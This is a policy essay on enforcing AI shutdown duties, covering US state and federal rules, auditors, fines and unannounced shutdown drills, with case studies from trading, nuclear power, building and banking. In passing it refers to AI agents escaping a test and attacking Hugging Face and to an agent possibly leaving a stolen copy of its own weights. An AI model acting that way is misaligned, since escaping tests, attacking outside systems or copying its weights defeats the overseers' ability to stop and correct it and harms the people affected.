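Illinois is the only state that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor. The audits are annual and begin in 2028. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that companies run a trial audit before the duty begins.

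The Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a company followed its own framework, so an audit may show only that the developer met weak commitments. The auditor is allowed to see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. Those limits protect trade secrets and model weights, but they would make it hard to reconstruct a failed shutdown from server logs, which can run to millions of lines.

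California chose to regulate AI auditors first. Lawmakers had removed audits from SB 53 (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). An earlier version of the bill would have delayed them until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws to build that industry. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of independent verification organisations, which must earn a state credential. Neither law requires developers to buy an audit.

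Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the independence rules for registered auditors. They may not have a financial or other interest likely to impair their judgement, or review their own earlier work. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of an audit must wait a year before auditing it. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom issued an order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

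The November report would go further and turn the credential into a licence. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke it if a verifier lost its independence or technical expertise. The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing cluster. The surcharge would discourage audits if they stay voluntary, and if they become compulsory, it would give companies a reason to buy the smallest audit that the law accepts.

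#### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal and external safety auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says Trump has encouraged "self-policing". According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

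On that timetable, the auditors will start work a month before they know the minimum standard. In January they can inspect the company and read its framework, but they can't fail it against a standard that doesn't exist. The short deadline still helps, because the companies will already have auditors under contract when the standards arrive, and a developer that refuses to be audited will stand out from the other five.

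#### Who picks the auditor, and who pays?

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The developer | The developer |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer |
| California's November report | Possibly the state | The developer, plus a surcharge |
| ARI's proposal | The government does the checking at first | Not specified |

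Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor will still want next year's contract, a "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators.

Letting a developer choose its auditor weakens enforcement far more than having it pay an auditor chosen by someone else. Suppose five honest auditors would each independently reject a borderline shutdown mechanism with a probability of 60 per cent. If the state assigns one at random, the mechanism passes 40 per cent of the time. If the developer can consult all five and hire the most lenient, it passes 92 per cent of the time.

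The state can assign auditors only if there are enough qualified ones to choose from, and there may not be enough yet. ARI proposes that the government do the checking itself until a healthy private market exists, then gradually hand the work to firms it has approved. This would be slow to set up, but it avoids asking a few young organisations to challenge their only customers.

### Applying general law after harm

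A government can also enforce an existing broad duty. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

General law doesn't depend on the definitions that cause trouble in the shutdown bills. A court can judge whether OpenAI took adequate care without deciding whether an escaped test still counts as "structured testing", or whether a law on commercial services covers an unreleased model. Victims may also be able to sue. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law don't let private people sue for breaches, but both preserve their rights under other laws.

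If the case reaches judgment, the court will have to explain which safeguards would have been adequate. It might find that a developer should have disconnected its test machines from the internet, or should have traced an attack to its own agents in less than four days. Other developers could then treat each finding as a rule. A settlement might include more precise terms, such as quarterly drills and an outside monitor, but it would bind only OpenAI and leave the law as vague as before.

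The drawback of lawsuits is timing. A lawsuit of this size can take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times before it ends. Judges also rule after the fact, when almost any accident looks foreseeable. A suit over harm requires harm to have occurred, so a court may have little to act on if a developer has no working shutdown mechanism but has been lucky so far.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sometimes act before an accident. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) says the agency is using its existing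 power to examine unfair or deceptive practices.

The FTC can treat a practice as deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, so a company that advertises a shutdown mechanism it has never tested could face an FTC case before anything goes wrong. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The unfairness test could also apply to a developer that made no promises, but the FTC would have to prove more than in a deception case.

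Deception law makes the state frameworks more useful. SB 53 requires companies to make public statements about safety, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can then check whether those statements are true. It can do the same with commitments made under the White House accord, which has no penalties of its own. Deception law also gives companies another reason to promise as little as possible. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it usually obtains an order that sets out what the company must do, in effect a detailed rule for that company, and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

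### A negotiated duty of care

No law so far directly requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough, a gap that ARI criticizes. In September 2026 Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would add this requirement. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which lawyers call a duty of care. The Secretary of Commerce could ask for proof and send government auditors to test products. Reuters couldn't find out what would qualify as "reasonable".

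American lawyers have an old formula for deciding whether a precaution is reasonable. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is necessary when it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. An official makes a similar calculation before ordering a shutdown, but here it applies to building the mechanism. Suppose a backup shutdown system costs $20 million a year and halves a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. It prevents $50 million of expected loss a year, so under this formula leaving it out is unreasonable. If the yearly chance of disaster is one in 10,000, the system prevents only $5 million, and the developer can reasonably do without it.

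Nobody can say which of those two probabilities is right. A duty of care would therefore depend on a number that the developer and the government would each estimate in its own favour. Officials could instead look at what other developers do, which is easier to establish. But if none of the large developers runs unannounced drills, not running them would count as reasonable by that standard.

The power to demand proof may matter more than the definition. In a lawsuit the state has to show what went wrong, but under this proposal the developer would have to show in advance that its precautions were adequate. Commerce could reject a weak answer and ask again. After several rounds with each company, officials would know what good evidence looked like and could publish guidance describing it. Commerce is better placed than most departments to do this because it already employs AI safety researchers.

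The talks had not produced an agreed bill by early December. AP reports that lawmakers still disagree about what to put in legislation and whether federal rules should override state ones. Thune and Cruz will lose their posts when Democrats take over the Senate in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majority at 56 seats, short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills and the 67 needed to override a veto. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI companies. Lau and colleagues also describe a reworked FRONTIER Act that would require audits where AI systems help build new models, though its Republican co-author had not accepted the changes.

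### What would an audit of a shutdown duty measure?

Enforcers will need evidence about the shutdown mechanism. California's November report recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate an emergency shutdown, but enforcers would learn little from a demonstration if the developer picks the date. The table shows how an auditor could test the duty to be "able to shut the system down promptly". Each measurement defines a word that the law leaves open, and the figures are illustrative.

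| What the auditor checks | What it settles | Example of the resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced drill | "Able": at any hour, with whoever is on duty | The auditor picks the time, and no one at the company knows it in advance |
| Time to stop | "Promptly" | 99 per cent of running copies stop within 15 minutes of the alarm, and the last within two hours |
| Share of copies stopped | "The system" | The auditor tests 300 copies at random, and none still responds |
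| Fallback | How much disruption a shutdown may cause | 95 per cent of priority customers are working on a backup within an hour |
| Written record | What counts as proof | Someone outside the developer's control keeps a timed log for five years |

The auditor could start the drill by raising a realistic false alarm in the monitoring system without telling staff it is a drill. The measured time would then include how long people take to notice the alarm, find someone with authority and make a decision. Staff must be able to learn that it is a drill before they do anything irreversible, so one senior manager should know about it and be able to call it off.

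Stopping a popular model for everyone would hurt customers, so the auditor could carry out one complete shutdown before the model's release, then stop one region or a random portion of the service each quarter. An agent with access to outside systems needs a fuller test. The auditor could have it start harmless tasks on other machines and check after the shutdown whether any were still running.

An average shutdown time can hide a few copies that keep running much longer. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies of a dangerous model stop in four minutes and the other 100 take three hours, the average is still under six minutes. The rule in the table therefore sets one time limit for almost all the copies and another for the last one.

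Random checks can keep the auditor's work manageable. If 300 copies chosen at random have all stopped, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are still running. That holds only if the auditor chooses from a complete list. The developer's own list may leave out a forgotten test server or a copy at a cloud company, so the auditor should compare it with cloud bills, chip inventories and network traffic, which may well take longer than the drill.

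For the fallback test, some priority customers would have to agree to switch to their backups during the drill. A hospital might welcome the chance to practice. The test would also show the hospital and the developer whether the backup had enough capacity, which they couldn't learn from a contract.

Each pass mark turns part of the principle into a detailed rule, and developers can then aim to meet the rule instead of serving the principle's purpose. An agency could delay this problem by collecting results for a year before setting any limits. Six developers running quarterly drills would produce 24 sets of results in that time, enough to see what is achievable. The agency should also keep the broad duty in force and let it override the limits, as John Braithwaite proposed for tax law.

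### Are the fines large enough?

The US House text of H.R. 9917 allows fines of up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). That is about $185 million a day.

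| Penalty | Maximum | Compared with Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | About 8 minutes' worth |
| Repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | About 23 minutes' worth |
| Ordinary violation of H.R. 9917 | $2 million a day | About 1 per cent |
| Defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | About 11 per cent |

California's legislature cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original $10 million would be less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue. The state laws must therefore work mainly through publicity and the fear of later lawsuits.

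Fines for defying an emergency order are better compared with a model's revenue after running costs than with its total revenue, since a company that stops a model also saves the cost of running it. Suppose a model brings in 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, or $74 million a day, and half of that is left after running costs. Keeping it on earns $37 million a day and costs $20 million a day in fines. On these assumptions, defying the order is profitable whenever the model accounts for more than about 22 per cent of revenue, which a developer's newest model easily could.

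Few companies would make the decision that way. The Secretary could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order the shutdown, and executives who ignore a court order can go to jail for contempt. Customers would leave too. Anthropic obeyed the June directive within hours. A company that quietly lets its shutdown mechanism stop working is probably a bigger danger than one that openly defies an order.

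The smaller fine deters neglect better than the larger one deters defiance. If keeping the mechanism working takes 50 engineers at $1 million each, it costs $50 million a year. A year of neglect could bring $730 million in fines, so neglect would cost more on average than maintenance if the chance of getting caught is above about 7 per cent. The Secretary must consider good faith and voluntary disclosure, which would usually lower the fine and raise that percentage. But the bill doesn't require drills, so the chance of getting caught could be very low until someone needs to use the mechanism.

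Fixed fines also go out of date as companies grow. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or about $15 million a day. A fine of $20 million a day would have exceeded that, but a year later it would have been 11 per cent of daily revenue. The bill requires Homeland Security to revise its definitions annually, but not the fines. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would not need revising as revenue grew.

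#### Thirty days to fix the problem

Under H.R. 9917, a violation that is trivial or results from a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is sensible for a late form or a faulty log, because it lets companies admit small mistakes and saves officials from arguing about them.

The 30-day repair clause covers even a shutdown mechanism that doesn't work, arguably the most important technical defect the bill is about. The 30 days run from discovery, so a company loses little by never testing. If an inspector finds the fault, the company can repair it in that time and owe nothing. The clause also applies to emergency orders. A developer that received an order and found that its switch was broken could take 30 days to fix it and avoid as much as $600 million in fines, while the dangerous model kept running.

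Congress could limit the clause to defects that the developer itself finds and reports, and exclude any failure to carry out an emergency order. Developers would then have a reason to run their own drills before an inspector did.

#### Should a good audit protect a company?

A safe harbour legally protects companies that follow a specified procedure. According to Mondaq, under one of California's new laws, an audit can help a company reduce its liability for harm. This gives developers a reason to buy audits that no law requires.

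ARI objects to the idea, arguing that compliance with a federal scheme shouldn't create immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. Its case is strong while developers can choose their own auditors, because a company could buy legal protection from the most lenient one. Annual audits also go out of date, since a certificate issued in March provides little information about an agent that the developer released in October.

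A narrower protection would avoid most of this. A court could treat a passed drill as evidence of reasonable care for the model and mechanism the auditor tested, until the developer substantially changed either. The protection should also apply only if the state or a regulator picked the auditor.

All three state laws contain another kind of safe harbour, which lets a developer meet some or all of its obligations by following a federal standard that state officials have designated as equivalent. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits. If Congress passed a law without that requirement, Illinois could keep its own audits unless the federal law overrode them.

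#### Who would judge the answers?

Cease and colleagues report that in November 2025 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's AI laws. This would be a small team for overseeing companies with thousands of engineers. SB 53 sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois sends them to its emergency management agency as well as its Attorney General. The emergency agencies know how to respond to floods and fires but have little reason to employ people who can read a model's logs.

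New York and Illinois deal with part of the problem by charging large developers for the cost of running their schemes. The office then doesn't compete with schools and hospitals for money, but it will still compete with AI companies for staff. A few engineers could time a shutdown drill and check a list of servers. Deciding whether a developer's overall precautions were "reasonable" would take many more, who would need to stay long enough to learn how each company's systems work.

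## What happened when other industries relied on broad principles and emergency stops?

Regulators in other industries have imposed broad safety duties without enough experts to check compliance, and several of these attempts led to official inquiries. The closest comparison with AI is automated trading, in which software sends orders to stock and futures exchanges faster than anyone can read them. Trading firms have had to learn to stop this software quickly, and American and European regulators have written very different rules about it.

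### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, began sending unintended orders while filling 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes it sent millions of orders and traded 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth over $6.6 billion and lost more than $460 million on them.

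*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the cause. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signaled when an order was complete, without retesting the routine. So the eighth server kept buying and selling for customers whose orders it had already filled.

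Knight was already subject to a broad SEC rule, which since July 2011 had required brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of their market access. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. The chief executive also had to certify compliance every year, but because of a drafting error he certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

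One trading group at Knight had a kind of kill switch that automatically stopped some strategies when they hit their loss limits. The order program had no such switch, and its staff had no instructions on when to disconnect it from the market. Before trading opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the fault, but nobody acted on them. The technology team tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old routine on those servers as well.

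The most useful lesson for AI is that Knight's engineers tried to understand the fault before stopping the system. Knight lost about $10 million for every minute the program ran. If the losses built up evenly, stopping everything after fifteen minutes, without knowing the cause, would have saved about $300 million. A shutdown duty is much less useful if staff believe they must diagnose the fault first.

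Fourteen months later, Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. In its order, the SEC partly clarified the phrase "reasonably designed" by explaining that a second technician's check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. This guidance could help other brokers, but it came after Knight had merged with a competitor.

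### Two ways to regulate trading software

The European Union responded to the risks of automated trading with a long and fairly detailed regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. To make this practical, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order. Compliance staff must always be able to contact someone who can use the function.

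The kill functionality is a fairly broad requirement, because the firm chooses the mechanism and the text doesn't define "immediately". Most of the detail is in the surrounding articles. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. Each year the firm must test whether its systems and controls can withstand twice the highest volume of the previous six months. It must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

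Those surrounding articles would have helped Knight more than the kill functionality. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades, and Knight's losses came from about four million of those. The automatic cut-off after repeated executions was the better safeguard against that failure. A duty only to stop inference has the same gap for AI agents, because it does not undo actions they have already taken.

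The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed a similar approach in 2015, revised it a year later, and then abandoned it. The revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), known as Regulation AT, would have required brokers and exchanges to have systems that could immediately disengage electronic trading, cancel some or all waiting orders, and block new ones. That list is about as detailed as the four abilities in H.R. 9917.

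Most of the opposition was to parts of the proposal other than the kill switch. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo dissented mainly because it would have let the CFTC obtain trading firms' source code without a subpoena. He also objected that the controls and testing rules were "one-size-fits-all" and asked for principles that would build on existing industry practice. The CFTC voted 3–2 to drop the proposal in June 2020. In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that Regulation AT would have "frozen in time" a set of controls drawn up in 2015.

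The three principles that the CFTC adopted in December 2020 total just over 70 words. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) require an exchange to have rules for traders that "prevent, detect, and mitigate" disruptions from electronic trading, to put every electronic order through risk controls designed to do the same, and to promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions.

| | European regulation | Regulation AT, 2016 version | CFTC principles |
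|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Firms that trade by algorithm | Trading firms, brokers and exchanges | Exchanges |
| Emergency stop | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders | Halt trading, cancel waiting orders, block new ones | Not mentioned |
| Speed | "Immediately", with alerts in five seconds | "Immediately" | No limit |
| Testing | Yearly, at twice peak volume | All trading algorithms before use | Left to the exchange |
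| Status | In force since 2018 | Withdrawn in 2020 | In force since 2021 |

The CFTC argued that exchanges understand their own risks best and already used kill switches and other controls. Critics such as the advocacy group Better Markets replied that the principles were too vague to enforce, and that exchanges earn money from the traders they would have to restrain. The CFTC pointed out that it had already enforced similar principles against a clearing house in 2019. But it left "market disruption" undefined in the rule itself, and its own advisers called part of its working description "amorphous".

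Commissioner Rostin Behnam cast the only vote against the principles. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020) argues that they codified what exchanges were already doing. He also thought the CFTC had wasted a very good test of automatic controls like those in Regulation AT. Such controls came into action on 20 April 2020, when the price of a US crude oil contract fell by more than $39 in twenty minutes and settled at −$37.63 a barrel. The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT about two months later, before its staff had had a meaningful opportunity to study how the controls had performed.

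In his *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Proposed Rules for Electronic Trading* (2020), Berkovitz supported the principles but opposed the withdrawal. When the final version came to a vote, he called it "an incremental step" in his *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020).

### Did Europe's detailed rules work better?

The best evidence on results comes from a trading mistake in London, where the European text still applied after the UK left the EU. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, found that Citi's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe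 before the trader cancelled the order.

Nearly every safeguard that depended on people failed. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, says the order set off 711 alerts in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. The trader could dismiss most of them without scrolling down. One monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 warnings it received. The team watching another system was on leave, and the colleagues covering for them didn't react to 284 alerts. The trader noticed the error himself about fifteen minutes after entering the order.

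Citi's limits were also too loose. The European text looks detailed because it requires a maximum order value, but it lets the firm choose the number, which is the most important part. Citi's London desk limited each company's shares within a basket to $2 billion and had no absolute limit on the whole basket, although its New York desk had one. After the incident, Citi cut the $2 billion limit to $250 million.

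The two regulators fined Citi a total of about £61.6 million. They relied on broad duties, such as the duty to act with "due skill, care and diligence", and on more specific but still open-ended requirements for trading controls. They had repeatedly warned Citi about its controls before the incident. So the more specific requirements didn't prevent the failure, and the broad duties let the regulators punish it without first finding a technical rule that covered it.

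The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms. All had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and their annual self-assessments had improved since 2018. Testing was much more uneven, with some firms using simulations that lacked sophistication. Some self-assessments also left out parts of the rules. The published findings don't cover the kill functionality. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements about their compliance, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

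FIA (2024), the futures industry's trade association, says that risk controls "when they were used, have proven effective" in volatile markets. That may well be right, but at Knight and Citi the problem was controls that were missing, badly set or easy to ignore. Nobody has compared the European and American approaches on equal terms. They cover different markets, and exchanges in both places also have their own automatic halts, so the record can't show whether detailed rules or principles are better.

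Trading resembles AI in its speed and in how humans monitor it, but the two differ in several ways. An exchange sees every order and can cut off a firm that has lost control, while no single body sees everything that AI agents do. Trading losses appear within minutes and fall largely on the firm responsible. Knight's software was also simply faulty and could not detect attempts to stop it. Trading is therefore easier to control than AI, yet firms with strong reasons to control it still made basic mistakes.

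### Nuclear reactors after the shutdown

US nuclear regulation combines a broad shutdown principle with many detailed requirements. The 1971 General Design Criteria require each commercial reactor to have a protection system that starts a shutdown automatically when conditions approach a danger point. Staff must be able to test this system while the reactor is running, and the system must fail into a safe state if it loses power. Each reactor must also have two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles.

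None of these criteria prescribes a specific design. Engineers find the detailed requirements and guidance in technical standards, guides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the technical specifications attached to each plant's licence. Those specifications set the test intervals and how quickly the control rods must drop into the core, typically within two or three seconds in a common type of US reactor.

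Even this arrangement once failed to catch faulty circuit breakers, at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983 the plant's safety system sent an automatic shutdown signal, but the breakers that should have released the control rods stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The NRC then discovered that the same breakers had failed three days earlier, when an operator happened to press the manual control at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. A part in the poorly maintained breakers had been sticking. Regulators had debated this kind of failure for more than a decade, and in 1984 the NRC required plants to add equipment that didn't depend on the normal shutdown system.

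The Salem case is good evidence for requiring two different ways to stop an AI system, such as a software command and a separate means of cutting the servers' power. It also shows that a successful stop can hide a failure. The first failure at Salem went unnoticed because a person had intervened in time.

A reactor remains dangerous after it stops. The fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. A common approximation gives this decay heat as a fraction of the reactor's earlier power:

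0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran before shutdown, both in seconds. For a reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives these figures.

| Time since shutdown | Share of earlier power | Heat still produced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
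| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW |

An hour after the reaction ends, the remaining heat could boil away about 50 tonnes of water every hour, so the plant needs working pumps and a power supply long afterwards. The design criteria therefore have separate requirements for removing this heat and for emergency cooling.

Two of the worst accidents at Western-designed nuclear plants happened after the reactors had shut down successfully. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the reactor shut down about eight seconds after the trouble started. A valve then stuck open, operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. At Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and all three cores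 melted.

An AI system's equivalent of decay heat is whatever it has already started, along with the services that depended on it. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much decay heat remains at any moment, but nobody can calculate what an AI agent will leave behind, which could be nothing or could include a stolen copy of its own weights. A law that followed the nuclear example would have separate requirements for stopping the system and for making what remains safe.

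The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that nuclear regulations had become so long and complex that they could work against safety, because companies and regulators concentrated on meeting them. Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw roughly the same thing in American nursing homes.

The comparison with AI is weakest on what regulators know in advance. The physics of a reactor is well understood, the NRC approves a design before the plant operates, and its inspectors work at every site. Unlike AI systems, control rods don't learn, and a reactor can't be copied to another continent overnight. The nuclear example supports pairing a broad principle with detailed tests for a stable technology under a strong regulator, but it offers less guidance for a technology that changes every few months.

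### New Zealand's leaky homes

Under its Building Act of 1991, New Zealand replaced a patchwork of prescriptive local building rules with a national code based on outcomes. The code's short provision on rain required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. A builder could follow an officially published solution or propose an alternative, and the local council or a private certifier decided whether the alternative complied.

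Over the following decade, builders put up thousands of houses in a fashionable Mediterranean style, with plaster-like cladding, complicated roofs and narrow eaves. Many had no gap behind the cladding to let water drain. From the late 1990s, builders could also frame houses in untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet. Rain got in at the joints around windows, decks and roofs, and the frames rotted out of sight.

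In 2002 an official panel chaired by Don Hunn, a former head of the public service, described a systemic failure across the industry. Plans often didn't show how the builder would keep water out at the joints, and councils approved them anyway. Inspectors had no number or simple test for whether a finished wall would stay dry, so they had to judge from experience that many lacked. They visited only at certain stages, and once the cladding was up they couldn't see the work behind it. Builders could also choose a private certifier instead of the council, so certifiers had some of the same commercial reasons to be lenient as an AI auditor chosen by its client.

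The government commissioned an estimate from the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2009. Their central estimate was 42,000 affected homes, with a range from 22,000 to 89,000, and a cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

In a 2003 study of the case, Peter May, an American political scientist, attributed the failure largely to weak accountability around the performance-based code. New Zealand's response fits his diagnosis. A new Building Act in 2004 replaced the national regulator, required councils to earn accreditation for their building work, and led to licences for builders. The code kept its broad requirement to keep water out, but the published solution for walls became much more specific and required a drained cavity in riskier designs.

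The principle alone may not be to blame. A change to a technical standard, which is a detailed document, led to the use of untreated timber. Vancouver also had a wave of rotting apartment buildings in the 1980s and 1990s, when Canadian building codes were mostly prescriptive. A bad detailed rule and a fashion for risky designs can do a lot of damage under either system.

The closest parallel with AI is the lack of a clear test. A council inspector had as much trouble checking for "undue dampness" as a state official would have checking for "adequate control" of an AI system. Houses are easier to fix than AI systems in one respect, though, because they stay in place and rot slowly. Once surveyors understood the fault, they could inspect and repair existing homes one by one.

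### Northern Rock and the principles-based regulator

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), whose reliance on broad principles Black analysed shortly before the worst of the financial crisis, supervised Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle. Northern Rock had grown very quickly on money borrowed from financial markets, and retail deposits had fallen from 62.7 per cent of its funding at the end of 1997 to 22.4 per cent at the end of 2006. When those markets froze in August 2007, it couldn't renew its borrowing. In September, news of emergency support from the Bank of England led depositors to queue outside its branches. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

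The relevant principle required a firm to "maintain adequate financial resources", and supporting rules made clear that this included enough cash to pay debts as they fell due. A supervisor could have used that wording to challenge Northern Rock's business plan, which depended on markets staying open.

The FSA's internal review, published in March 2008, found that its supervisors had scheduled full assessments of Northern Rock only every three years, the longest interval available. They hadn't given the bank a programme for reducing its risks or followed up properly with its managers as market conditions changed. In July 2007, weeks before the crisis, Northern Rock announced a dividend increase of about 30 per cent after the FSA approved its use of a new method for calculating capital. The House of Commons Treasury Committee blamed the directors for a reckless business model and the FSA for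 a systematic failure of duty.

It is still debatable whether the principles themselves were at fault. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in March 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, published a review the same month that put more weight on the regulator's philosophy of supervision. Supervisors had focused on whether firms had suitable systems and processes, assuming that managers and markets were better judges of the business itself.

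The case for blaming supervision is stronger. Northern Rock met the detailed numerical rules on capital, which gave no warning that it would run out of cash. American banks had a longer rulebook, yet IndyMac and Washington Mutual both failed in 2008. The UK replaced the FSA in 2013, but its successors kept short, general principles, which Citi breached in 2022. The biggest change was that supervisors became more willing to challenge a firm's own judgement.

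Defenders of the principles still have to explain why the supervision was so weak. An agency that tells firms to decide how to comply may come to believe it shouldn't second-guess them. AI regulators could easily develop the same habit, since the laws in California, New York and Illinois all begin with a document the company writes about itself. Bank supervisors could have seen the danger in Northern Rock's published accounts, but officials have no comparable accounts of an AI developer's risks to check.

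### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

British offshore oil regulation is the usual example of a broad duty that worked. On 6 July 1988, night-shift workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The managers of two connected platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept producing after the first explosion, and the oil helped feed the fire. They could have stopped, but were reluctant to halt expensive production without clear authority.

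Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 and found the existing detailed rules and inspections inadequate. Since 1992, regulations have required the operator of every installation to submit a safety case, a documented argument that it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An installation can't operate until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, accepts the case. Later regulations required operators to have independent specialists verify the equipment on which safety depends.

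The government used detailed rules as well as the broad duty. In 1989, before the inquiry reported, it required emergency shutdown valves on the pipelines connected to platforms and specified where they went and how often operators had to test them. Engineers knew how to build these valves, so the government had no reason to wait for wider reform.

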